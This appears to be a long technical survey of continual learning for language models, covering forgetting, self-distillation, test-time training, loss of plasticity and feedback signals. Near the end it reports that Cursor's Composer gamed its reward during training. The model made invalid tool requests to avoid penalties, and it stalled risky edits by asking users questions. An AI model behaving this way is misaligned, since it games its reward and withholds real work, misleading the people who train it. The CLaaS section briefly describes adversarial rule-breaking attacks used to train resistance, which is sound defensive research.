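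In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests were too easy because the models may have been pretrained on similar material. They trained models with 2 to 8 billion weights on five recent sets of problems, one set after another. The problems all involved images, including medical pictures, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-weight model. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods that compare several of the model's answers to the same question.

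| Training method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning lost 11 to 14 points and imitation lost 22. Many reinforcement-learning methods already penalise changes in the model's behaviour, but only on examples of the current task. Luo and colleagues show that this protects earlier tasks only if they resemble the current one. Their method, CPO, is similar to EWC but needs less computation. It penalises further changes to the weights that moved most while the model learned each earlier task. When they instead chose the same number of weights at random, final accuracy was 56.2%, hardly better than with GSPO alone.

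The size of the change may not fully explain forgetting either. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two training runs in which the models' outputs drifted by almost the same amount, but one model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other, which had trained on its own outputs, kept 95%. The experiment was small and measured drift differently from *RL's Razor*, so it doesn't refute the KL result, but it suggests that developers can't rely on a single number to predict forgetting.

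### Moving a context into the weights

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and a finance manager who corrects a report doesn't give one. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using the model's ability to learn from its context. The same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked example or a correction in its context.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the student first attempts a task. The teacher, which has an expert's solution in its context, then gives its probabilities for each token of the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning. On a set of requests for software tools, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with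 the expert solution in its context. The teacher also stayed much closer to the original model's behaviour (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained by imitation did (1.26). When one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill, while training by imitation lost it once the next task began.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results from SDPO, a similar method whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. They used it to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, then fell to 34.4% by the end, and its tool-use score ended far below its starting level. In a version whose teacher kept changing along with the student, performance fell to almost zero. A model trained with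 GRPO improved less at first but finished with higher scores than the original model in every category.

The likely cause is that a teacher copied from the student has the same flaws, and trains them back into the student with every token. Wang and colleagues repaired much of the damage within a single subject by updating the teacher only occasionally. Self-distillation seems to work well when the teacher is reliable and the tasks are similar, but we can't assume it will work across very different tasks.

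The context can also be a whole document. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a small set of keys and values, the numbers that attention reads, to replace the much larger cache of a long text. The model's weights stay frozen, so this is halfway between notes and learning in the weights. To create the training data, the model generates questions about the document and answers them. Some questions are about a name or a date, and others combine the document with outside knowledge, such as the name of a chief executive's spouse when the document names only the executive. A cartridge saves memory every time someone uses the document, but making one requires a training run, and a changed document requires another.

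Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, put the lesson in the model itself. The model reads the context, writes questions for which it might be useful and answers them. It then learns to give the same answers without the context. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small addition to them, either a LoRA-style adapter or a few new units in each layer. The researchers measure success as the share of the context's benefit that survives once the context is gone:

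share recovered = (score after training − original score) / (score with context − original score)

Researchers taught a 14-billion-weight model 50 facts, one update at a time. The version with new units recovered 88.9% of the benefit and kept 99.8% of the model's performance on unrelated tests. The best older fact-editing method recovered 28.5% of the benefit.

Replay was essential to this. Before each update, the model answered its earlier practice questions again, and the new training included those answers. Zhang and colleagues stored only the questions, not the original documents or answers. With replay, accuracy on the early facts stayed above 96% after 25 further updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% in the version with new units and 8.0% in the version with adapters. This happened even though the weights holding the early facts were frozen, because new weights alter the signals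 that reach the old ones.

### Models that write their own training data

Cortex uses a fixed method to turn a document into practice questions. SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), instead trains the model to write useful training data. Given a passage, the model writes several "self-edits", which are sets of training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. SEAL trains a copy of the model on each self-edit, tests the copy, and uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kind that worked. Accuracy on questions about passages the model could no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. The data SEAL wrote also worked better than data from GPT-4.1, OpenAI's larger commercial model.

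SEAL shows that a model can learn to write good training data for itself, but every candidate self-edit needs its own training run and a test with known answers. A firm could justify that effort for a manual that hundreds of employees use, but probably not for one exchange-rate rule. Later updates can also still overwrite earlier ones.

### Learning while in service

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", combines several of these methods in a system that learns while people use it. The system connects to an agent through an ordinary chat interface. One GPU answers requests, and the system saves each conversation with its score in a buffer. A second GPU continually draws conversations from the buffer to train a LoRA adapter, which the system loads into the live model without stopping it. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation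 takes 30 to 60, so training doesn't slow the service down.

Fallah and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The model had to follow a set of rules while another model made up to three attempts to trick it into breaking one, with later attempts building on what had failed. A program checked every reply. The 100 scenarios were split into five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers tested the model on all five, including those still to come.

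| Method | Success on groups still to come | Loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Not given | Not given | 27.2% |
| Feedback kept in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

All three methods that changed the weights, including the standard reinforcement-learning methods REINFORCE++ and PPO, beat learning from the context. Their success on groups the model hadn't yet trained on matters most, because it shows that the model learned to resist tricks in new scenarios. SDPO did far better here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because every scenario trained the same basic skill. Learning two different skills in turn, such as resisting manipulation and then writing code, would be a harder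 test.

However, the comparison doesn't show that changing the weights works better than keeping good notes. The version that learned from its context received a raw log of earlier attacks and results, up to 20,000 tokens, and dropped the oldest entries when it ran out of room. Unlike Tablan and colleagues' agent at the simulated bank, it didn't turn its log into short rules. The model did slightly worse with the log than with no learning at all, which suggests the log was mostly a distraction. With 8 billion weights, the model may also be too small to use a long context well.

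Replay served a different purpose here than in pretraining. A real customer has each conversation only once, so the system trains on the same record several times to learn more from it. With REINFORCE++, final success was 31.2% when a conversation left the buffer after one update and 43.9% when it could stay for 25. When it could stay for 50, training collapsed. By then the model had changed so much that its old answers no longer represented its current behaviour, so it was losing the advantage that *RL's Razor* describes.

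A correction factor reduces this problem. The factor is the probability that the current model gives to an old answer divided by the probability that the earlier model gave it, with a limit on how much an unusual ratio can affect the update. SDPO worked better with old conversations, and its score rose from 45.3% with one update to 75.2% with 50.

### Storing a fact and acquiring a skill

A model can repeat a new fact without being able to use it. After their 50 updates, Zhang and colleagues found that both versions of Cortex stated the new facts correctly about 95% of the time. But when a question required a further step of reasoning, the version with new units was right 49.4% of the time and the version with adapters 30.7%. For instance, a model taught that A is B's father might name B's father correctly but fail to work out who B's grandfather is.

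Forgetting doesn't explain most of this gap, because it was already there right after each update, when the scores were 52.4% and 36.1%. The model had learned to answer a certain kind of question correctly. Similarly, an expenses assistant might recite the rule about the day of the stay and still convert a deposit at the wrong rate. Most of this research tests learning by asking for the fact in slightly different words, which can make the learning look more complete than it is.

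A skill has to work on cases the model hasn't practised. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the documentation of 15 recently released Python packages, then asked them to solve 150 new programming problems without it. The 14-billion-weight model recovered between 66% and 74% of the benefit of having the documentation. Code that runs correctly on a new problem is much better evidence of a usable skill than a recited fact. However, the model already knew how to program in Python and was learning only how to call some new functions.

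Distilling a context into the weights doesn't help if the model can't do the task even with the right document in front of it, because the teacher then has nothing useful to pass on. Zhang and colleagues call that a failure of capability, and their method addresses only failures of memory. The best model failed about 60% of the tasks at the simulated bank even with the relevant rules in its prompt, so those were failures of capability in this sense.

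Practice can sometimes help a model more than written advice does. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on successful attempts at a text game about household chores, the 14-billion-weight model improved about 1.3 times as much as it had with written advice. CLaaS also improved at something that its log of past attacks didn't help with. Both results support the view that training can teach a model things that notes can't, but both relied on a reliable way of telling success from failure. Neither shows that the model formed new concepts, since it may only have applied its existing ones more consistently.

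### Evidence from larger models

Most of these findings come from models far smaller than the ones people use at work. Lin and colleagues' results on memory slots, the main experiments in *RL's Razor* and the CLaaS comparison all involve models with 8 billion weights or fewer. *RL's Razor* says that nobody knows whether its law holds for the largest models.

Cortex provides the best evidence from larger models. On GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion weights, Cortex recovered 73% to 80% of the benefit of the Python documentation when the model learned all 15 packages together. In the household game, it recovered slightly more than the full benefit and kept about 95% of the model's other abilities. But each of these results came from a single round of training. Cortex tested the sequence of 50 updates only on the 14-billion-weight model, and an office that makes five corrections a day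 would reach 50 in two weeks.

The method also failed on one realistic task, simulated customer service for airlines and shops. Written advice raised the success rate of a 20-billion-weight model from 60.3% to 64.7%. After training, the version with new units scored 62.0% without the advice, and the version with adapters scored 56.3%, below the original 60.3%. The advice had helped only a little, so these differences may be partly noise.

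Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), larger models kept more of their helpful and safe behaviour after training on school mathematics, at the same KL divergence. Fallah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forgetting got worse as models grew. Both findings could be true, since the two studies measured different abilities, and a larger model has more room for new lessons but also more abilities to lose.

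Commercial practice doesn't settle the question either. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that no company yet updates a model's weights continuously from user data at scale. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, comes close. It has retrained its Composer model on users' sessions as often as every five hours, but it trains one model for everyone on the pooled sessions, so a correction from a single firm has little influence on the next version.

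## Network designs meant to keep learning

Even Cursor's frequent updates come from a training process separate from the model's work. Some researchers instead design networks in which certain weights change as the model processes text. So far these designs mainly help with long texts, and they usually discard the changes when the text ends. Networks also tend to get worse at learning after long training, which would be a problem for a network that kept the changes.

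### A small model inside the layer

The memory that attention needs grows with the text. Recurrent networks, an older design, squeeze everything they have read into a state of fixed size, which saves memory but loses detail. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turned that state into a small model and trained it on the text as it arrived. Researchers call this test-time training. It revives the idea of fast weights, which change while the rest of the network stays fixed, and which *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) links to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1992. The update rule is ordinary gradient descent:

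W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W_t stands for the small model's weights after token t, x_t for the numbers that represent the token, and η for the learning rate. The loss ℓ needs no human feedback. The layer computes a key and a value from each token, as attention does, and the small model trains by predicting the value from the key.

Suppose the small model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and a token arrives with key 1 and value 3. The model predicts 0 × 1 = 0, so the loss is (0 − 3)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight rises to 1.5. The layer then computes a query from the same token and passes it through the updated model, so a query of 1 gives an output of 1.5. If another token with the same key and value arrives, the weight rises to 2.25, closer to the correct value of 3, so the layer is learning the association without storing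 either token.

In practice, the small model inside each layer is a grid of weights or a two-layer network, and the layer calculates gradients for 16 tokens at once to run faster. Conventional training beforehand determines how the layer computes its keys, values and queries, so that what the small model learns helps the whole network predict text.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, these networks, like a standard language model, kept getting better at predicting text as they read more of it, up to 32,000 tokens. Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000. The two-layer version of these networks seemed more promising for long texts but was slow to run.

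### What Titans adds

The basic rule learns most from surprising tokens, which produce large gradients. But an important passage may start with a surprise and continue with tokens that are easy to predict. The small model also has limited room, so old associations eventually get in the way of new ones. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a design from Google, address the first problem with momentum and the second with decay. In slightly changed notation:

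S_t = βS_(t−1) − η∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

W_t = (1 − α)W_(t−1) + S_t

S carries part of the last update forward, and α sets how much of the memory fades at each step. In the example, the first token moved the weight from 0 to 1.5, so S is 1.5. Suppose the next token produces no gradient. With β = 0.5, half of the previous update carries over, so without decay the weight would still rise by 0.75, to 2.25. With α = 0.1, the old weight first shrinks to 1.35, so the result is 2.1. The network computes new values of α, β and η for each token, so it can keep a passage in memory or clear the memory when the subject changes.

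Removing decay from the Titans memory lowered its accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum lowered it to 87.1%. A model with Sun and colleagues' layers found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens in 4.4% of tests. The Titans memory found it in 80.2% of tests on its own and 97.4% when combined with attention.

An independent test was less encouraging. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*. The memory improved results when they trained it together with the rest of the network. But when they froze everything else and let only the memory learn from new articles, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place after 50 passes, and further training slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. This suggests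 that developers can't make a frozen model a continual learner just by attaching a memory that updates itself. However, the networks tested were small and read at most 512 tokens, so the findings don't refute Google's results on long texts.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

In a standard language model, each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately and holds much of what the model learned in pretraining. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe the two as opposite extremes, because attention takes in new information with every token while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Their HOPE model adds levels between these extremes by using a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals.

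HOPE combines a chain of blocks that update at different rates with a version of the Titans memory that also learns how to produce its own keys, values and learning rates. If one block updates every 512 tokens and another every 2,048, a text of 8,192 tokens changes the first 16 times and the second four times. The first block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. The second may still hold the lost information, and training links the blocks so that some of it can return to the first.

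The experiment with Manchu and Kalamang, in which a model using ordinary in-context learning lost much of the first language after learning the second, comes from this work. Behrouz and colleagues adapted Llama 3, an open-weight model, by making its feed-forward layers update at different speeds and training it on another 15 billion tokens. With three extra levels of memory, the adapted model learned the two languages in turn almost as well as a model using ordinary in-context learning learned each one separately.

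Trained from scratch, HOPE averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard model of the same size. It was much worse than the standard model at exact recall. When asked to retrieve the right one of several similar items from 16,000 tokens of text, HOPE succeeded 14.8% of the time and the standard model 61.4%. A version of HOPE with full attention scored 60.8% on the same test, so the slower memories seem to work better alongside attention than in place of it.

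### Preparing a model to learn as it reads

Predicting values from keys is only indirectly related to a language model's real task, predicting the next token. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained the model directly on that task, using the text it was processing. After every 1,000 or so tokens, one training step changes the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so information from older text has to be stored in the changed weights. Each updated part of the network also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

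Tandon and colleagues also changed pretraining. Developers normally look for weights W₀ that predict well without further training, by minimising the average of ℓ_t(W₀). They instead minimised the average of ℓ_t(W_(t−1)), the loss at each token after the model has learned from the text before it. This finds weights that are a good starting point for learning. In a toy network without attention, test-time training hardly helped when it started from normally trained weights, but it nearly matched full attention when it started from these.

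At 128,000 tokens, the full-sized version predicted text slightly better than a model with full attention and processed it 2.7 times faster. However, most of its advantage came early in the text, and some appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before the first update. Tandon and colleagues think the starting weights are better because they only need to suit the next stretch of text, and later updates will handle the rest. The better average therefore shows that the model kept up with full attention over a long text, but not that it learned more from it.

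It was poor at recalling details. At 128,000 tokens, it found a hidden passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. An expenses assistant with such a memory might learn how a company likes its reports written but forget a booking number. Training was also 3.4 times slower than normal at 8,000 tokens, which matters because developers do most pretraining on short texts.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. It lets the last grid of weights in some of the model's feed-forward layers change after every 512 to 1,024 tokens. Each update links the layer's current signals to information about the tokens that came next. The model keeps full attention, so it doesn't have to give up exact recall. Preparing the model took about 35 billion tokens of further training in the main experiment.

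Feng and colleagues gave comparison models the same extra training without the changing weights. On a set of long-text tests at 64,000 tokens, the changing weights raised three models' scores by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points, though the gain for one shrank to 1.2 points when it also used another method for handling long texts. At 4,000 tokens, one of the three did slightly worse. *Select-TTT* (2026) extends the method by making the updates depend on the query.

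| Design | What changes while the model reads | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' layers | A small model that replaces attention | 1.3 billion weights |
| Titans | A separate memory network | 760 million |
| HOPE | Feed-forward blocks, at different speeds | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion adapted |
| End-to-end training | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network | 3 billion |
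| In-place training | One grid of weights in some feed-forward layers | 14 billion |

### What survives the session

Usually nothing learned from one text carries over to the next. Sun and colleagues' layers train a new small model for each text, and Feng and colleagues restore the original weights after every document so that information doesn't leak into the next one. *Nested Learning* classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge disappears with the context. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, uses the term "test time memorization" instead for the same reason. The expenses assistant would therefore lose its March correction by April, just as a frozen model without notes would.

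HOPE's slower blocks could in principle retain what they learn for longer, but its tests cover learning within one stream of text or tasks, not months of separate sessions. The mathematics doesn't require a reset between sessions, so a developer could save a user's changed weights and load them the next day. For a version of Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights, this would require storing 88 million numbers, or 176 MB at two bytes each. The network would then keep training for as long as the user kept using it, risking catastrophic forgetting and, eventually, loss of plasticity.

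### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity makes a network worse at learning new abilities, whether or not it keeps its old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to create a long series of simple tasks, each of which required the network to learn to tell two classes apart. There are about half a million possible pairs, so they could keep supplying new tasks of similar average difficulty.

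The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the output layer. The researchers tested it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones couldn't lower its score. The earlier training left the network worse at learning than a new one. In one set of runs, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model's.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then five more at a time, up to 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, because it could build on what it had already learned. By the end it was about five percentage points less accurate. A simulated four-legged robot also got worse at learning to walk when the floor's friction kept changing.

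Several things seem to go wrong inside such networks. Many units output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If training makes this happen for every input, the unit's gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't bring it back. Weights also tend to grow, so each update changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Units that started with different random weights may also come to do much the same thing, leaving the network with less variety to build on.

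### Resetting units that do little

Developers normally set random weights only once, before training begins. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, keeps adding a little randomness throughout. Ordinary backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the gradients. The new method also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

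The training program occasionally resets a unit with one of the lowest scores. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the reset unit has no immediate effect on the network's answers. The unit then can't be reset again for a while, which gives it time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the replacement rate was one in 100,000 per update, so a layer of 512 units had one reset about every 200 updates.

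With these resets, the network learned late ImageNet tasks at least as well as early ones. Simpler methods that kept the weights small also helped, which supports the idea that growing weights are part of the problem.

### Does it happen in language models?

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the *Nature* study. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then went through the languages again with fresh text. After every round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded it.

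At first, knowing more of the other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The smallest got worse straight after the first round, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

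T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model has trained on. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline starts. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts that the decline will start after 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly matches an earlier study by other researchers, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

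Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making a network larger delays loss of plasticity but can't prevent it. For the largest models, the delay may outlast training. If the formula held for a model with a trillion weights, the decline would begin after about 540 trillion tokens, while developers now train on tens of trillions. This prediction is little more than a guess, because such a model would be more than 3,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. Still, it gives no reason to think that loss of plasticity limits today's biggest models.

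The three smaller models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity eventually, so frequent changes of task aren't the only cause. Inactive units don't fully explain the loss either. In one layer of a model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units had become nearly inactive. But in a 12-million-weight model, which lost more plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth round while learning continued to get worse. Resetting inactive units may therefore be only part of the solution. Other proposals include pulling the weights more strongly towards zero, which can preserve plasticity with some loss of performance in pretraining.

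### Sutton and Javed's programme

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab together, see continual learning as basic to intelligence. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton said of the field, "They feel they need to call it continual learning. It's just learning." Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which they set out in a 2024 paper. Under this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it roughly and should keep adjusting that approximation to its current situation.

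Continual learning can help even if the world never changes. Suppose a robot can remember only one number and has to predict the temperature of each room it enters. The best fixed number is the average for the whole building, but if neighbouring rooms are similar, the robot will do better by updating the number to the temperature of the last room. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" on the same grounds, since any simulator is also far simpler than the world.

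The argument is persuasive that a system should keep updating, but it doesn't settle where the update should happen. A frozen language model can read the last room's temperature in its context, or in a note, and make the same prediction. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed would need cases where the adjustment is too large for the context or too hard to express there.

Their proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving with a condition for stopping, such as walking until you reach the door. The knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen if the agent takes an option. A household robot built this way might notice that open doors are useful and set itself the task of opening one. It would practise until it had a reliable option, learn what usually happens next, and use that prediction to plan how to fetch something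 from another room. It would also track which observations, options and predictions proved useful, and replace the rest. The robot would do all of this while it worked, with no separate training phase. Sutton described the design as a vision when he presented it in 2025, and acknowledged that it depends on reliable continual learning in deep networks, which researchers don't yet have.

He has since become more confident about that part. According to Sequoia Capital, he estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by building on continual backpropagation. The first claim is a judgement rather than a measurement. The second goes beyond the published evidence, because the experiments in *Nature* tested whether a network could learn its next task, not whether it remembered earlier ones. Resetting little-used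 units could itself cause forgetting. For example, an accounting assistant may barely use the units it needs for the year-end accounts during the other eleven months. A related method from Alberta, utility-based perturbed gradient descent, tries to prevent both forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn. It makes smaller changes to useful weights and larger, noisier ones to the rest, but its tests also used small networks.

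The main reason to doubt the whole programme is that its tests have been small. The 18-layer network in the *Nature* study has about 11 million weights, while the largest open-weight language models have about a trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention one attempt to preserve both plasticity and old skills in language models with more than a billion weights, but it covered only eight tasks, probably too few for loss of plasticity to appear. Oak Lab's goal is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. At one byte per weight, just storing a trillion weights takes 13 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together can draw about 9,000 watts.

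*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton's best-known essay, argues that the most effective methods in the long run are general ones that keep improving as computing power grows. Continual backpropagation is general and adds little computation, so it might well be such a method, but nobody has yet published a trial on a model as large as those that companies deploy.

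## Where the feedback for learning comes from

To get better at a job, a system needs feedback on its work. Adapters, memory layers and continual backpropagation help a network store lessons, but they don't determine what the lessons should be. Networks that train as they read get better at predicting text, but this won't reveal a wrong exchange rate in an expense report, because the report reads just as smoothly as a correct one.

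### Four signals from ordinary work

The expenses assistant could learn from several kinds of feedback that an office already produces:

| Signal | Example | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | A program checks that the totals add up | Within seconds | It catches only errors that someone thought to test for |
| Acceptance or rejection | The finance manager approves the report or sends it back | Within days | A busy manager may approve a bad report |
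| Written correction | The manager writes that the rate should be the one on the day of the stay | Within days | Writing takes effort, so there are few corrections |
| Later outcome | An auditor challenges the accounts | After months | It is hard to trace to a particular decision |

Programming has the best supply of quick feedback. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* points out that code compiles or fails, and that a developer keeps a patch or rewrites it. It counts more than 20 start-ups whose business depends on systems that learn after release. It expects regular updates to model weights to come first in work that is plentiful, valuable and easy to judge.

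Corrections are scarcer, but a system can reuse them. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a robot system that turns people's corrections into a library of skills. The system needed human help an average of 4.67 times per trial with an empty library, and 0.83 times with skills saved from the same person's previous session on a different task. Only six people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Users also correct a system's work by editing it, without writing any explanation. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats these edits as feedback, which requires no extra effort from users.

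### How much a verdict can teach

Information theory limits how much a system can learn from a pass or a fail. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in one verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, which happens when the system succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, a verdict carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the system nearly always fails and another failure is no surprise. A sentence of correction can carry much more. If it picks out one mistake from 1,000 equally likely ones, it carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, as much as some 120 verdicts at a 1% success rate.

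In reinforcement learning, a model may produce 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a single verdict on its work, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. If a model gave the correct next token a probability of 1%, seeing that token supplies about 6.6 bits of information. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

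Yet reinforcement learning sometimes produces large gains in as few as ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, while a verdict concerns only success at the task. A few relevant bits are enough if the model almost has the skill already, but far too few to learn a language from scratch. On this account, verdicts could teach the expenses assistant to choose the right rate reliably if it already did so sometimes, but could hardly teach it a rule that it never tries.

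### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the assistant takes 300 steps to prepare a report, chooses the wrong exchange rate at step 40, and is told at the end that the manager has rejected the report. The other 299 steps may have been fine. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which steps caused the rejection.

GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, hardly tries to solve it. In its simplest form, every token in an attempt gets the same credit:

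credit = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass. Every token in those two gets a credit of +0.75, which is the reward minus the average of 0.25. Every token in the other six gets −0.25, even in a failed attempt with 299 good steps. Over many attempts this partly evens out, because good steps also appear in successful attempts. But if all eight fail, which happens 92% of the time at a 1% success rate, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

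An older approach, temporal-difference learning, trains the system to predict its chance of eventual success after each step. If the prediction drops from 80% to 30% at step 40, that step immediately gets a credit of −0.5. This could help with outcomes that take months, but only if the predictions are good. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, adding such predictions to the training of language models has worked less well than GRPO.

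Written feedback offers another solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced SDPO, the self-distillation method that did best in the CLaaS experiment. The model rereads its own attempt with the feedback in its context, and each token gets its own credit:

credit = ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

Suppose the assistant gave "payment" a probability of 0.6 and wrote it where it should have written "stay". With the manager's correction in the context, the probability of "payment" falls to 0.03, so its credit is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3. Words that the correction doesn't affect get credits near zero.

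Hübotter and colleagues used a method called SDPO to train a model with 8 billion weights on competitive programming problems, with error messages as feedback. The model solved 48.8% of the problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. SDPO also found solutions to very hard problems with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. It can learn before the first success because the error messages from failed attempts contain useful information.

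Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied the same idea to 14,000 real conversations, using the user's next message as the feedback. If someone asks for a yes or a no and then complains about getting a whole sentence, training on the complaint makes the extra words less likely. A model with 8 billion weights improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five tests of chat quality, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one chat test but lost 1.2 on hard programming and mathematics prompts. About 6,000 other conversations could not be used for training because the user never replied. The experiment shows that ordinary chat contains a usable signal, but the gains were mostly small and are weak evidence about learning a particular job.

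### A programming model that trains on its users

The best-documented case of a commercial language model learning from live use is Composer, which Cursor updates every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor records how users respond to the model's work, turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It tests each new version for lost abilities before releasing it. Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from the current model or a very recent one, which makes training more stable. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions.

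In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, but the changes look like modest improvements to a model that was already useful.

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task and thereby avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

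Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work unsupervised for longer. Users would then judge a finished result instead of a single edit, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring this kind of training closer to learning on the job.

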